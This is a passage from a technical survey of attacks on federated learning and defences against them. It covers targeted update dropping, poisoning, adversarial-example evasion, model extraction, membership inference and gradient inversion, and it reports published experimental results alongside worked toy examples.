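| Fashion-MNIST | 55% | 53% | 38% | 23% | 1% |
| DBPedia | 53% | 54% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Dropping five clients at random had almost no effect, while dropping five chosen clients on DBPedia reduced accuracy on the target class to nearly zero. The effect on EMNIST was much smaller, partly because the attacker was worse at identifying the right clients. The fall from 87% to 17% reported in the paper's introduction comes from a different DBPedia experiment, with 300 rounds and unencrypted traffic. With encryption, target-class accuracy in that experiment fell to 22%. Overall accuracy fell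 only from 96% to 91% without encryption and to 92% with it, so someone checking only overall accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

The attack can work even when the attacker sees only part of the network. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients cut accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value.

Accidental dropouts show a similar pattern. In *Keep It Simple* (2023), federated training worked well even when clients dropped out at random, but the effect on accuracy depended on which site was missing. Accuracy fell by almost 10% when one site's participation went from 50% to 25%, but by less than 5% when either of two other sites dropped out.

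The experiments by Severi and colleagues favour the attacker in two ways. First, they put the whole target class on a small group of clients. If many clients had a few examples each, blocking five of them would matter much less. Second, each client took part in many rounds. With 60 clients, ten places per round and 200 rounds, a client took part about 33 times. A typical phone in the training of Google's Japanese keyboard model took part about twice, which is too few rounds for an attacker to learn much about it.

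The method for encrypted traffic also fails if every client joins every round, as is usual among organisations, because all clients then receive the same credit. But the attacker may already know which member of such a network matters, because anyone can find out, for example, which hospital specialises in a disease.

### Combining dropping with poisoning

Severi's team also combined dropping with model poisoning. On EMNIST, poisoning did more damage than dropping when there was no defence. With clipping and unencrypted traffic, dropping did more damage. Dropping seven clients cut accuracy on the target class from 80% to 59%, while poisoning through seven malicious clients cut it to 66%. Doing both cut it to 40%. Clipping limits what malicious clients can add to the average, but it cannot restore dropped updates.

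In their defence, up-sampling, the server uses the attacker's own method to identify the clients that help most with the class it wants to protect, then selects them more often. In the experiments, it doubled their chances. With 60 clients, each normally has a 1 in 60 chance of filling any given place. If the server identifies 15 important clients, their chance rises to 1 in 30 each, while that of the other 45 falls to 1 in 90 each. Blocked clients still cannot get through, but important clients the attacker missed take part more often.

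In the DBPedia experiment where dropping cut accuracy from 87% to 17%, up-sampling raised it to 96%. When the attacker added poisoning, accuracy fell to 0%. Up-sampling alone raised it to only 3% and clipping alone did not raise it at all, but using both raised it to 94%. On EMNIST, with the target class on only nine clients, dropping cut accuracy from 92% to 25%, and up-sampling raised it to only 76%.

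The defence works better when client traffic is encrypted, because the server can read individual updates and the attacker cannot. Secure aggregation removes this advantage by hiding individual updates from both. Even so, up-sampling reached 96% on the same DBPedia class when the attacker only dropped updates.

The attack may still have had an effect even when accuracy is above the original level, because the comparison model was trained without up-sampling. Severi's team says up-sampling can help any class that few clients hold, even without an attack. The operator must also know which class to protect and have examples of it. An operator who does not expect an attack on a particular minority language would have no reason to collect examples of it.

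Up-sampling gives more influence to the few clients that have data on a rare class, but a robust aggregation rule such as the median may ignore their updates. Severi's team paired up-sampling with clipping, which keeps at least part of every update.

### Short training and early rounds

When Severi and colleagues halved the EMNIST training to 50 rounds, dropping updates appeared to do more damage than poisoning. They attribute this to dropping delaying the examples of a class that a model needs before it can start learning that class. The difference shrinks later in training. The finding seems to apply mainly to servers that use clipping, because without clipping even a few poisoning clients did severe damage in the same 50-round experiments.

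Khan and his co-authors found that short training can help against poisoning. On MNIST, the 2019 attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of slow training. Federated averaging reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered that only to 96%. Shortening training to limit poisoning may therefore make dropping updates more effective relative to poisoning. But no experiment has compared the two attacks under the same conditions, and Khan's team studied attacks on overall accuracy while Severi's studied attacks on one class.

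Early rounds may also matter because using too little data in them can permanently lower accuracy. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 64 clients. Each client used only part of its data at first and switched to the full set after a chosen number of rounds. If the switch came as late as round 20, the final accuracy was lower however long training continued. The effect persisted when they changed the learning rate, the batch size and other settings. *Carpe Diem* (2025) takes these critical learning periods into account in contracts that give clients an incentive to take part.

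This suggests that an attacker might do lasting damage by blocking clients only at the start. But Yan and colleagues did not study an attack, and they reduced the data on every client instead of removing a few clients. Severi's team had the attacker keep blocking clients until training ended, so their results do not show whether the model would have recovered.

An attacker that has to identify its targets also misses the early rounds, but this made little lasting difference on DBPedia. When the attacker knew five of the right clients from the start and blocked them throughout, accuracy on the target class was 3% at round 100. When it first had to identify them from encrypted traffic, accuracy was 19%. By round 200, accuracy was 6% in both cases.

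Clients can also withhold their updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks in which malicious clients join the training and then withdraw at a critical stage. It warns that a medical model could work poorly for minority patients if the clients that represent them drop out. It recommends tracking who drops out and when, because the number of missing clients may reveal little. For example, blocking five of 60 clients removes about 8% of them, but in Google's first production system between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a round anyway.

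## Evasion against the released model

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the released model gives the wrong answer. The model's parameters do not change. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it gets past other people's filters. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) notes that people sometimes mistake evasion for data poisoning because both involve manipulated data, but an evasive input affects only the prediction for that input.

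Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, especially if the change is too small for a person to notice. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes a well-known case in which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a very slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a way to compute an adversarial example in one step:

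x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the loss would change if each part of the input increased slightly. The method uses only the gradient's signs, so it changes every pixel or other feature by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Training uses similar calculations to lower the loss by changing θ, whereas the attacker changes x and keeps θ fixed.

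Suppose a spam filter computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ from two features of a message. Its weights are (2, −1), and it blocks any message with a positive score. A spam message with features (1, 1) scores 1, so the filter blocks it. The attacker then moves each feature by ε = 0.4 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the first to 0.6 and raises the second to 1.4. The new score is 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the message gets through.

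The score fell by 1.2, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.4 × (2 + 1). No change of up to 0.4 per feature could lower the score further, so the method finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier.

With more features, much smaller changes are enough. If a classifier has 1,000 features and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, moving each feature by only 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Its error rate was 99% on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, where pixels ranged from 0 to 1.

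The method works on neural networks, but probably not for the reason its inventors gave. They argued that neural networks, too, are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later contradicted this, reporting that networks were more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

Stronger attacks take several smaller steps. They recalculate the gradient after each one and pull the input back if it has moved further from the original than the attacker allows. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which most of the experiments below use.

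### What a participant can do that an outsider cannot

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient directly, and malicious clients receive those parameters in the server's broadcasts. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a federated model needs extra protection against white-box evasion. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* makes the same argument and contrasts federated training with training in a data centre, where black-box attacks are the more natural concern.

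A participant can compute an adversarial example on its own copy of the model, check that it works and then send it to another client. All the preparation happens on the attacker's device, so the server has nothing to detect during training.

The strength of this argument depends on who else has the parameters. If a keyboard maker installs its finished model on every phone, people who took no part in training can attack it in the same way, and they could do so even if the company had trained the model centrally. Participants' only advantage is more time to prepare. Federated training makes a bigger difference if customers can reach the finished model only through an interface, because participants then have much better access than customers do.

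An old copy of the model may be good enough for the attack. In the spam example, the attack depends only on the signs of the weights. A client whose copy has the weights (1.7, −1.2) would make the same change to the message, so the finished filter would still score it at −0.2. Adversarial examples for neural networks also often transfer, meaning that they work on models other than the one the attacker used to compute them.

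Transfer can fail if the models differ enough. Suppose the victim's filter has weights (−1, 2). It also gives the original message a score of 1, but it scores the altered message at −0.6 + 2.8 = 2.2, so the attack has raised the spam score instead of lowering it. To evade this filter, the attacker would have had to change both features in the opposite direction.

Li, Gao and Wang (2023) object in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* that participants often cannot read the parameters in practice. A participant using Google's Gboard app would have to break into the app or decrypt its traffic. The attack then takes more work but is still possible, at least in Google's older system, where phones received the model during training.

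Participants can have a different advantage in vertical federated learning, where each organisation holds different features of the same records. For example, a bank and a shop might combine their data about the same customers for each prediction. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes attacks in which one participant's input dominates the joint result, for instance to favour a fraudulent transaction. The participant can attack even if it never sees the full model, because it supplies part of the input.

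### Attacks from one client on another

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared attacks by participants with attacks by outsiders. They divided each of three datasets unevenly among 40 clients and trained models in three ways: all clients shared one model, each client trained alone, or clients jointly trained three models and each used its own weighted combination of them, a form of personalised federated learning.

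Every client then used PGD to create adversarial examples on its own model and tried them on all the others. The outsider needed a substitute model, which Kim's team trained by rerunning federated averaging from a different random starting point. The team also repeated the experiment with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

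| Training method | No attack | Attack by a participant | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Separate local models | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Shared model, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Separate local models, adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Personalised models, adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% |

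Without a defence, participants had only a tiny advantage over outsiders in attacking the shared model, because the outsider's substitute worked almost as well. The gap was wider on the other two datasets. On celebrity photographs, the shared model was right 13% of the time against outsiders and 0% against participants. On fake-news detection, the figures were 25% and 0%.

Adversarial training made access to the parameters much more useful to an attacker. On CIFAR-10 it stopped most of the outsider's attacks, but the participant could compute new attacks against the hardened model. On fake news, the hardened shared model was 61% accurate under attack by an outsider and still 0% accurate under attack by a participant. Testing a defence only against outsiders would therefore greatly overstate how well it protects clients from one another.

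Personalisation helped because the attacker's model no longer matched the victim's. Combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack by participants from 30% to 48%, the 60% relative improvement that Kim's team reports, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 14 percentage points. Several malicious clients did more damage to personalised models by combining their attacks, though adversarial training largely prevented the extra damage.

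The figures may understate how well separate and personalised models resist attack. Kim and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's own data but used the attacker's data for the attacks. If a client had few pictures of ships in its training data, its model might misclassify the attacker's pictures of ships even if they were unaltered.

Li, Gao and Wang studied participants who cannot read the model's parameters. These clients follow the protocol throughout training, then pool their own data to train a substitute. In the main experiments, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly and at random among 100 clients. They measured success by the transfer rate, which is the share of images fooling the substitute that also fooled the federated model, counting only images the federated model would otherwise have classified correctly.

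With data from 20 clients, the transfer rate was about 90% for a large network and 50% for a small one. Better training of the substitute and a stronger attack raised the rate above 80% with data from only three clients. Data from a similar source that was not used in the training worked less well, and a related dataset with different classes did not work.

An attacker without such data could query the model and train a substitute on its answers. This did slightly better than the basic attack but needed 500 queries to match the amount of data one client holds. The malicious clients did better than the query attack when they trained their substitute in a federated way. Hiding the parameters therefore does not remove a participant's advantage, at least when clients have similar data. Transfer became harder as the clients' data became less alike or the server averaged more clients in each round.

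Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the effect of clients' data in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*. They used FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises local models for moving too far from the model the server broadcast. The attacker and the victim have identical parameters at the start of a round. Their models then diverge as each trains on its own data, and they diverge faster if their mixes of classes differ.

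Xiong and colleagues derived an upper limit on the difference between the losses of the attacker's and the victim's models on the same adversarial example. The limit is lower when the two clients have similar data. When the difference is small, an example that causes a large loss on the attacker's model also causes a large loss on the victim's. But the difference can be small even when the limit is high, so the result does not guarantee that clients with unusual data are safe.

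The experiments support this reading. Xiong's team trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, with 10 or 100 clients. Clients whose data differed more tended to have larger differences in loss, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. But accuracy under attack was below 1% for every undefended model, whether or not clients had similar data. Differences between clients weakened transfer somewhat, but far too little to protect clients without a defence.

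### Training a model to resist evasion

Adversarial training is the main defence. For each batch of examples, the training program first looks for small changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed examples. Formally, it looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε.

In the spam example, the weights (2, −1) give the message a score of 1, but an attacker with ε = 0.4 can reduce it to −0.2. A filter with the weights (1, 0) also gives the message a score of 1, but the same attacker can only reduce it to 0.6. Adversarial training therefore favours the second filter on this message. However, this filter ignores the second feature, which might have helped it classify other messages.

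Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples made with the one-step method, which cut its error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to combine adversarial training with federated learning. In this method, each client uses the model it receives to create adversarial examples from its own data, trains on a mixture of altered and unaltered examples, and sends its update as usual.

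Zizzo's team first tested an easy case in which 51 clients held equal shares of the data and all joined every round. The table compares this case with adversarial training on all the data in one place.

| Dataset | Central: no attack | Central: under attack | Federated: no attack | Federated: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 93% | 99% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89% | 80% | 89% | 69% |
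| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 39% | 70% | 36% |

The method was difficult to train on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, with 3,500 clients and only three of them training in each round. Training did not converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial from the start. It converged when the share was 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the next 2,300. The final model was right 34% of the time under attack, compared with 0% for ordinary federated averaging, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 72%. Central adversarial training reached 37% under attack and 82% on unaltered images, so most of the loss in ordinary accuracy came from combining the defence with federated training.

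Even these results somewhat overstated the models' robustness. Accuracy under attack fell by a further 10% to 20% when the team tested the FEMNIST models with more attack steps and repeated attempts. An operator who cannot inspect clients' data would also find it hard to search for a training schedule as specific as the one that worked.

### The cost for phones

Every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps, a client makes eleven such passes for each batch of adversarial examples instead of one. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, uses the one-step method to save clients this work. Training against more steps usually gives stronger protection, but Kim's team found that most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from the first five steps. In their system, clients with spare computing power can create extra adversarial examples to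 make up for similar clients that lack the power to do so.

Memory is another problem because adversarial training works better with large models. In *FedProphet*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a small model with one that needed five times as much memory. On CIFAR-10, the larger model raised ordinary accuracy from 67% to 80% and accuracy under attack from 54% to 57%. A phone without enough memory has to keep moving parts of the model to and from storage, which can take longer than the training itself.

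FedProphet divides the model into modules that a phone trains one at a time. Tang and colleagues report that this reduced memory use by 80% and made training up to 10.8 times faster, with almost the same accuracy and robustness as training the whole model at once.

### Why differences between clients make the defence harder

During adversarial training, clients with different data also create different adversarial examples, even from the same message. Suppose two clients both have the message (1, 1), but local training has given one the weights (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). With ε = 0.4, the first client trains on the altered message (0.6, 1.4) and the second on (1.4, 0.6).

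Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, found that adversarial training pushes clients' models further apart, and that stronger adversarial examples increase this effect. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with five clients, accuracy under attack fell sharply late in training, compared with central training. They propose giving clients with a low loss on adversarial examples more weight than those with a high loss. This improved robustness, but like robust aggregation, it could also reduce the influence of an honest hospital with unusual patients.

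In 2026 experiments by Xiong and colleagues with one type of network on CIFAR-10, federated adversarial training kept accuracy under attack at 78% to 84% when clients had similar data, but only 45% to 49% when they did not. Accuracy without an attack fell much less, from 94% to 86%. Xiong's team then added a trainable filter that weakens the parts of an input most sensitive to attack. With dissimilar data, the filter raised accuracy under attack by about five percentage points on that network and eight or nine on a larger one. On SVHN, the gain was only one to three points.

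Another approach is to make clients' data more alike. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) describes experiments in which each client had only one or two classes of its own and also received a common set of examples. Sharing these examples raised accuracy both with and without an attack. The approach requires data that every client is allowed to see, which hospitals or banks might not have.

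Other researchers let the attacks used in training differ from client to client. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) presents a method in which each client trains its own generator of adversarial noise, and compares it with a single generator that all clients share. The tests use text classification with ten clients whose data differ greatly.

### A defence that has to come before the attack

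Adversarial training has to happen before the model is released, so the operator must decide what kind of change to defend against, and how large, without having seen the attacks. The defence mainly works against the kinds of change used in training. A model trained to ignore slight noise in a photograph may still fail if an attacker rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. The operator would then need to train and release a new version, while clients continued to use the vulnerable one. Malicious clients may also sabotage the defence by poisoning the training.

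Honest clients who have their own copy of the model can defend it after release. Kim and colleagues found that training the shared model further on each client's own data made it more resistant to attacks by other participants, because the copies drifted apart. Too much extra training made the models overfit and reduced their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Customers who use the model through an interface depend on the operator to retrain it.

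## Extraction, inversion and membership inference

Three other attacks on a released model take information from it rather than make it give wrong answers. Model extraction gives the attacker a copy of the model, model inversion reveals features of the training data, and membership inference indicates whether a particular record was in that data. Ferrag and colleagues place all three after deployment. This leaves out much of the risk from inversion and membership inference, because updates and unfinished models from training can reveal similar information, sometimes more reliably.

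### Copying a model

The usual extraction attack needs only black-box access. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records the answers and trains a copy on these pairs. For the spam filter with the score 2x₁ − x₂, two queries are enough if the attacker can see the score and knows that it is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. The input (1, 0) returns 2 and (0, 1) returns −1, which are the two weights. If the filter only reports whether it blocked a message, each answer reveals much less, so the attacker needs more queries. With a neural network, the attacker usually settles for a copy that gives the same answers on most inputs.

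Whether extraction makes sense in federated learning depends on the attacker. A customer of a hosted service has to extract the model by querying it, as they would if the operator had trained it centrally. Federated training mainly adds another way to get the model, since any client that holds a copy could leak it.

A participant usually has no need to extract the model, because in the standard workflow described in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* every client receives the finished model. A dishonest client could sell its copy or use it outside the network, and query limits would not prevent this. A participant has a reason to extract the model only if the operator keeps the finished version on a server. Even then, a bank that took part in every round already has a nearly finished version, while a phone that only uploads data has none.

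Personalised models give participants something to extract. Suppose two banks start from the same shared fraud detector and each trains it further on its own customers' data. Neither bank has the other's version, which reflects the other bank's customers and the fraud it has seen. To copy that version, a bank would have to query it, for example by submitting payments and seeing which ones it blocks. The bank would have a better starting point than an outsider because it already has the shared model.

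This case best fits the description of extraction in the survey by Ferrag and colleagues, in which malicious clients build local models that work the same way as honest clients' models. Building them would be pointless if all clients already had the same model.

### Working back from a label

In model inversion, the attacker picks a class and looks for an input that the model strongly associates with it. They can start from a blank image and change it step by step to raise the model's confidence in that class. With white-box access, the gradient shows how to change each pixel, as in evasion, except that the total change doesn't have to be small.

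Model inversion produces an example that is typical of a class and may not match any single training example. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it in this way from training data extraction, which recovers individual examples. The harm from inversion therefore depends on what a class contains. In a face-recognition model, each class may be one person, so a typical image shows what that person looks like, whereas a typical image from the class "cat" reveals nothing private.

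A broad class can reveal more when the data is federated. If only one hospital in a network treats a certain disease, the typical features of that disease's class describe that hospital's patients.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes a related attack called attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a particular record and uses the model to infer the rest. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's age and medication might try to infer the diagnosis.

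Researchers use the word "inversion" inconsistently. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses "model inversion" for attacks on the local models that clients upload during training. These are gradient inversion attacks in this report's terminology, and they need information that a finished model does not contain.

### Testing for one record

Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis.

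Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model on a random set of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from that set or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say whether the record was in the training set. Random guessing is right half the time.

The simplest strategy is the loss-threshold test from Yeom's team. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" if a record's loss is below a chosen threshold. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would call a record with p = 0.9 (loss 0.11) a member and one with p = 0.4 (loss 0.92) a non-member.

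Membership inference works better when a model overfits, meaning it performs much better on its training records than on new ones. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is enough to make common kinds of model vulnerable.

However, a model may have a very low loss on an easy record, such as a clear photograph of a cat, even if the record wasn't in its training data. Carlini's team therefore calibrated the test to each record. Their attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's losses on it are closer to the real model's loss. Suppose the losses on an unusual record are around 3 for models trained without it and around 0.5 for models trained with it. A loss of 0.6 then strongly suggests membership, although the simple test with a threshold of 0.5 would classify the record as a non-member. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses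 are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) also reports that setting a threshold for each record greatly improves membership inference.

### Why false accusations matter

Many studies measure membership inference by its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues argue that this hides whether the attacker can be sure about anyone, which matters most. They compare two hypothetical attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, so it is a serious threat to the users it identifies. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user, so it isn't a serious threat to anyone.

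One recommended measure of a membership inference attack is its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. An attack that identifies 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 50 people correctly and 1 wrongly. An attack that identifies 60% at a false-positive rate of 40% flags 600 correctly and 400 wrongly. The second attack is more accurate overall, but a person it flags is much more likely to be a non-member.

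The attacker's accusations also become less reliable as the number of non-members grows. If the attacker tests a million non-members instead of 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false accusations alongside the 50 correct ones. An attacker who already suspects that a particular patient visited a particular hospital therefore needs much weaker evidence than one who searches a whole country's records.

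The loss-threshold test does badly by this standard. Carlini and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 25,000 images, with another 25,000 as non-members. The test was 60% accurate overall but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Only 48% of the images with the lowest 1% of losses, which the test ranked as most likely to be members, were members, while all of the images with the highest 1% of losses were non-members. The calibrated attack identified ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks.

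### Reconstructing data from an update

Gradient inversion can reconstruct a client's training data from the update the client sends during training. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and a client trains it on one record, (3, 5), with a squared-error loss. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the matching input, and the gradient for b is the error. If the error is 0.2, the three gradients are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third gives 3 and 5, which is the client's record.

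If the client also trains on the record (1, 1), with an error of 0.3, the gradients add up to 0.9, 1.3 and 0.5. The same division now gives 1.8 and 2.6, a blend that matches neither record.

For larger models, the server usually searches for the data instead. It starts with random inputs, calculates the gradient they would produce on the model the client received, and adjusts them until that gradient is close to the client's real one. It can also favour inputs that look realistic, such as images in which neighbouring pixels have similar colours.

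*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed these attacks and tested them under more realistic conditions than most earlier work. Earlier studies often assumed that a client puts all its data into one batch and takes a single training step, but clients in federated averaging take many steps. The later gradients are computed from parameters that have already changed, and the server receives only the combined effect of all the steps.

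In one test, a client trained on four CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the reconstruction error, measured by how different the original and reconstructed images look. Du and colleagues treat a reconstruction with an error above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

| Training steps before the update | Direct search | Search with a pre-trained image generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
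| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 |

A client with thousands of examples would normally take far more than eight steps.

Larger amounts of data also make reconstruction harder. A batch of 64 colour images of 128 by 128 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers. Du's team proved that if the model has fewer parameters than that, at least one other set of inputs gives exactly the same gradient, so even a perfect search could end with the wrong images. In practice, the attacks did poorly even with much less data than this limit. They worked well with fewer than 30 images of less than 64 by 64 pixels. They also tended to miss the most important details, recovering, for example, the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

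The attacks worked mainly early in training. Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers for 100 rounds and attacked them throughout. Reconstructions from one of them, VGG-11, revealed nothing useful after about round 15. In a test with 100 clients, rounding each value in the updates to two bits stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Clipping the updates had almost no effect on the attacks.

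Du's team concludes that gradient inversion is a limited threat in practice. This seems right for large, well-trained image models, but an attacker who cannot reconstruct the images from an update may still infer their labels, and a label can be sensitive if it records what someone bought. Attacks on language models are less well studied, and a defence that stops the best current attacks could fail against better ones.

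These tests assume an honest-but-curious server that sees each client's update, which secure aggregation would hide. A malicious server can get much better reconstructions by changing the model it sends out, but Du and colleagues consider this impractical because clients could notice. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a statistical check that clients can run on the model's parameters before training, and argues that such checks keep these attacks from seriously threatening practical systems. This depends on someone independent of the server controlling the check, but on a phone, the company that runs the server may also have written the app.

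### What the rounds reveal that the finished model does not

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) compares membership inference on finished models with the same attack during federated training. The attacks use the gradient of the loss on the target record. Training pushes this gradient towards zero for records in the training set, so it can reveal membership even when the model's outputs do not. In the federated experiments, four participants trained a model together. The server saw each participant's updates from five rounds, while an attacking participant saw only the combined model.

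The table shows the attacks' accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%. AlexNet and DenseNet are image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The finished models were separate models with ordinary central training.

| Model or data | Finished model | Server, observing only | Participant, observing only | Server, interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 75.1% | 85.1% | 73.1% | 92.1% |
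| DenseNet | 74.3% | 79.2% | 72.2% | 87.3% |
| Hospital records | 68.3% | 66.4% | 62.4% | 71.7% |
| Shopping records | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.8% | 82.5% |

The server did better than the attacker with a finished model on the two image classifiers, but slightly worse on the hospital and shopping records. Nasr and colleagues attribute the lower figures to averaging, which reduces each participant's effect on the shared model. Participants who only observed did worse than the attacker with a finished model in all four cases. They also did worse in larger groups, with accuracy on AlexNet falling from 89% with two participants to 67% with five.

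These comparisons do not isolate the effect of timing, because the finished models came from different training runs with different amounts of data. The attacker also had a lot of help in most of the experiments, where it already knew half of the members and used them to learn what members look like. The study reports its federated results only as overall accuracy, which does not show how many members the attacker could identify with confidence.

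In federated training, the server's attack worked better on later rounds. Against AlexNet, it was 57% accurate when it used five rounds from the first 25, and 85% accurate when it used five between rounds 100 and 300. Nasr's team suggests that a model learns general features first and details specific to individual records later.

The server could infer membership even more accurately by interfering with training. It altered the model to raise the loss on a target record, then checked whether a participant's training quickly lowered it again, which would suggest that the participant had the record. The attack worked best when the server also withheld the other participants' updates from the targeted participant. An ordinary participant can also use altered updates to infer membership. *Find a Scapegoat* reports a 2025 test on hospital records in which malicious participants raised the accuracy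 of membership inference from 64% to 90% when updates were combined by plain averaging.

More recent work measures how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging few non-members. In *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a server that follows the protocol and sees every client's updates. In each round, the server calculates the gradient that the target record would produce and measures how closely each client's update matches its direction. It uses the other clients' updates to estimate how closely an update would match if the client did not have the record. If the target client's updates match unusually well over many rounds, the server concludes that the client trained on the record.

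The main experiments used 10 clients and 300 rounds. The table shows the percentage of members each attack identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate, for AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Members caught |
|---|---|
| Loss-threshold test | 0.18% |
| Loss followed over many rounds | 25% |
| Direction of the client's update | 7% |
| Direction averaged over many rounds | 55% |
| FedMIA | 67% |

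With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, FedMIA would correctly identify about 670 members and wrongly flag 1 non-member, while the loss-threshold test would correctly identify about two members.

This gap overstates the difference between attacks during training and attacks on a released model, because the loss-threshold test is a weak attack on any model and the comparison does not include the calibrated attack by Carlini's team. Still, both simpler measures caught many more members when the server followed them over many rounds, which is good evidence that the training history contains information that a single version of the model does not. FedMIA was much less effective on image generators, where it caught 3% to 4.5% of members.

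The server can also use what it sees to work out which client holds a particular record. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) calls this source inference and describes a method that a server can use without disrupting training. In a hospital network, the attack could reveal which hospital treated a patient.

Membership inference and gradient inversion respond differently to the same training choices:

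| Change | Gradient inversion | Membership inference by the server |
|---|---|---|
| More local training before each update | Harder | Easier |
| Later rounds | Harder | Mostly easier |

An operator who lengthens local training to prevent reconstruction may therefore make members easier to identify. The number of clients creates a similar conflict. More clients made FedMIA more effective, because the server had more updates to compare, but made Nasr's participant attack less effective, because the participant saw only the average.

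### Whether privacy attacks belong after deployment

Ferrag and colleagues correctly place extraction by querying a released model and inversion of a finished model, but they misplace gradient inversion, and their placement of membership inference is incomplete. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) divides federated membership inference attacks into update-based and trend-based attacks, both of which use information from training.

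Whether an attack targets privacy during training or after deployment depends on which information the attacker uses, not on when the attacker does the calculation. A server could store every update and search them for a particular patient years after the model's release. This would still be an attack on privacy during training, because the evidence comes from the updates, not the released model.

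If the operator releases several versions of a model, an attacker can also infer which training records were added later. Nasr and colleagues trained models on one set of records and then trained them further on new ones. By comparing the two versions, an attacker could tell the original records from the new ones with 58% to 64% accuracy. A user who keeps version 1 after installing version 2 could do the same. This is a post-deployment attack because both versions are already fixed.

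An operator can limit queries to a hosted model or reduce overfitting before release, but neither measure protects the updates from earlier training rounds. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that defences designed to protect a single version of the model, such as the final one, are insufficient against attackers who follow it through training. Those attackers may be other clients as well as the server.

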